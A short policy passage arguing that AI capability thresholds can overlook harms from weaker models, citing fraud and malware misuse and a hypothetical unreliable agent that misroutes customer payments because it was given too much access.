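Capability thresholds can also draw attention away from weaker systems. Anterola and colleagues estimate that about 73 per cent of the extra damage from AI comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, which don't require the most capable models. Anthropic has published an analysis of how attackers already misuse generally available models. No capability threshold would stop fraudsters from using models that could already write convincing emails two years ago.

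Weak systems can also do damage by accident if people give them too much access. Suppose a company lets an old, unreliable agent change its customers' bank details, and the agent gets one change in 500 wrong. Over 100,000 changes, it would send 200 customers' money to the wrong account. The same company might keep a far more capable model on an isolated computer, where it can only answer questions about chemistry. Reviewers who started with benchmark scores would spend their time on the chemistry model, but they would find the problem with the agent if they started by checking what each system can access.
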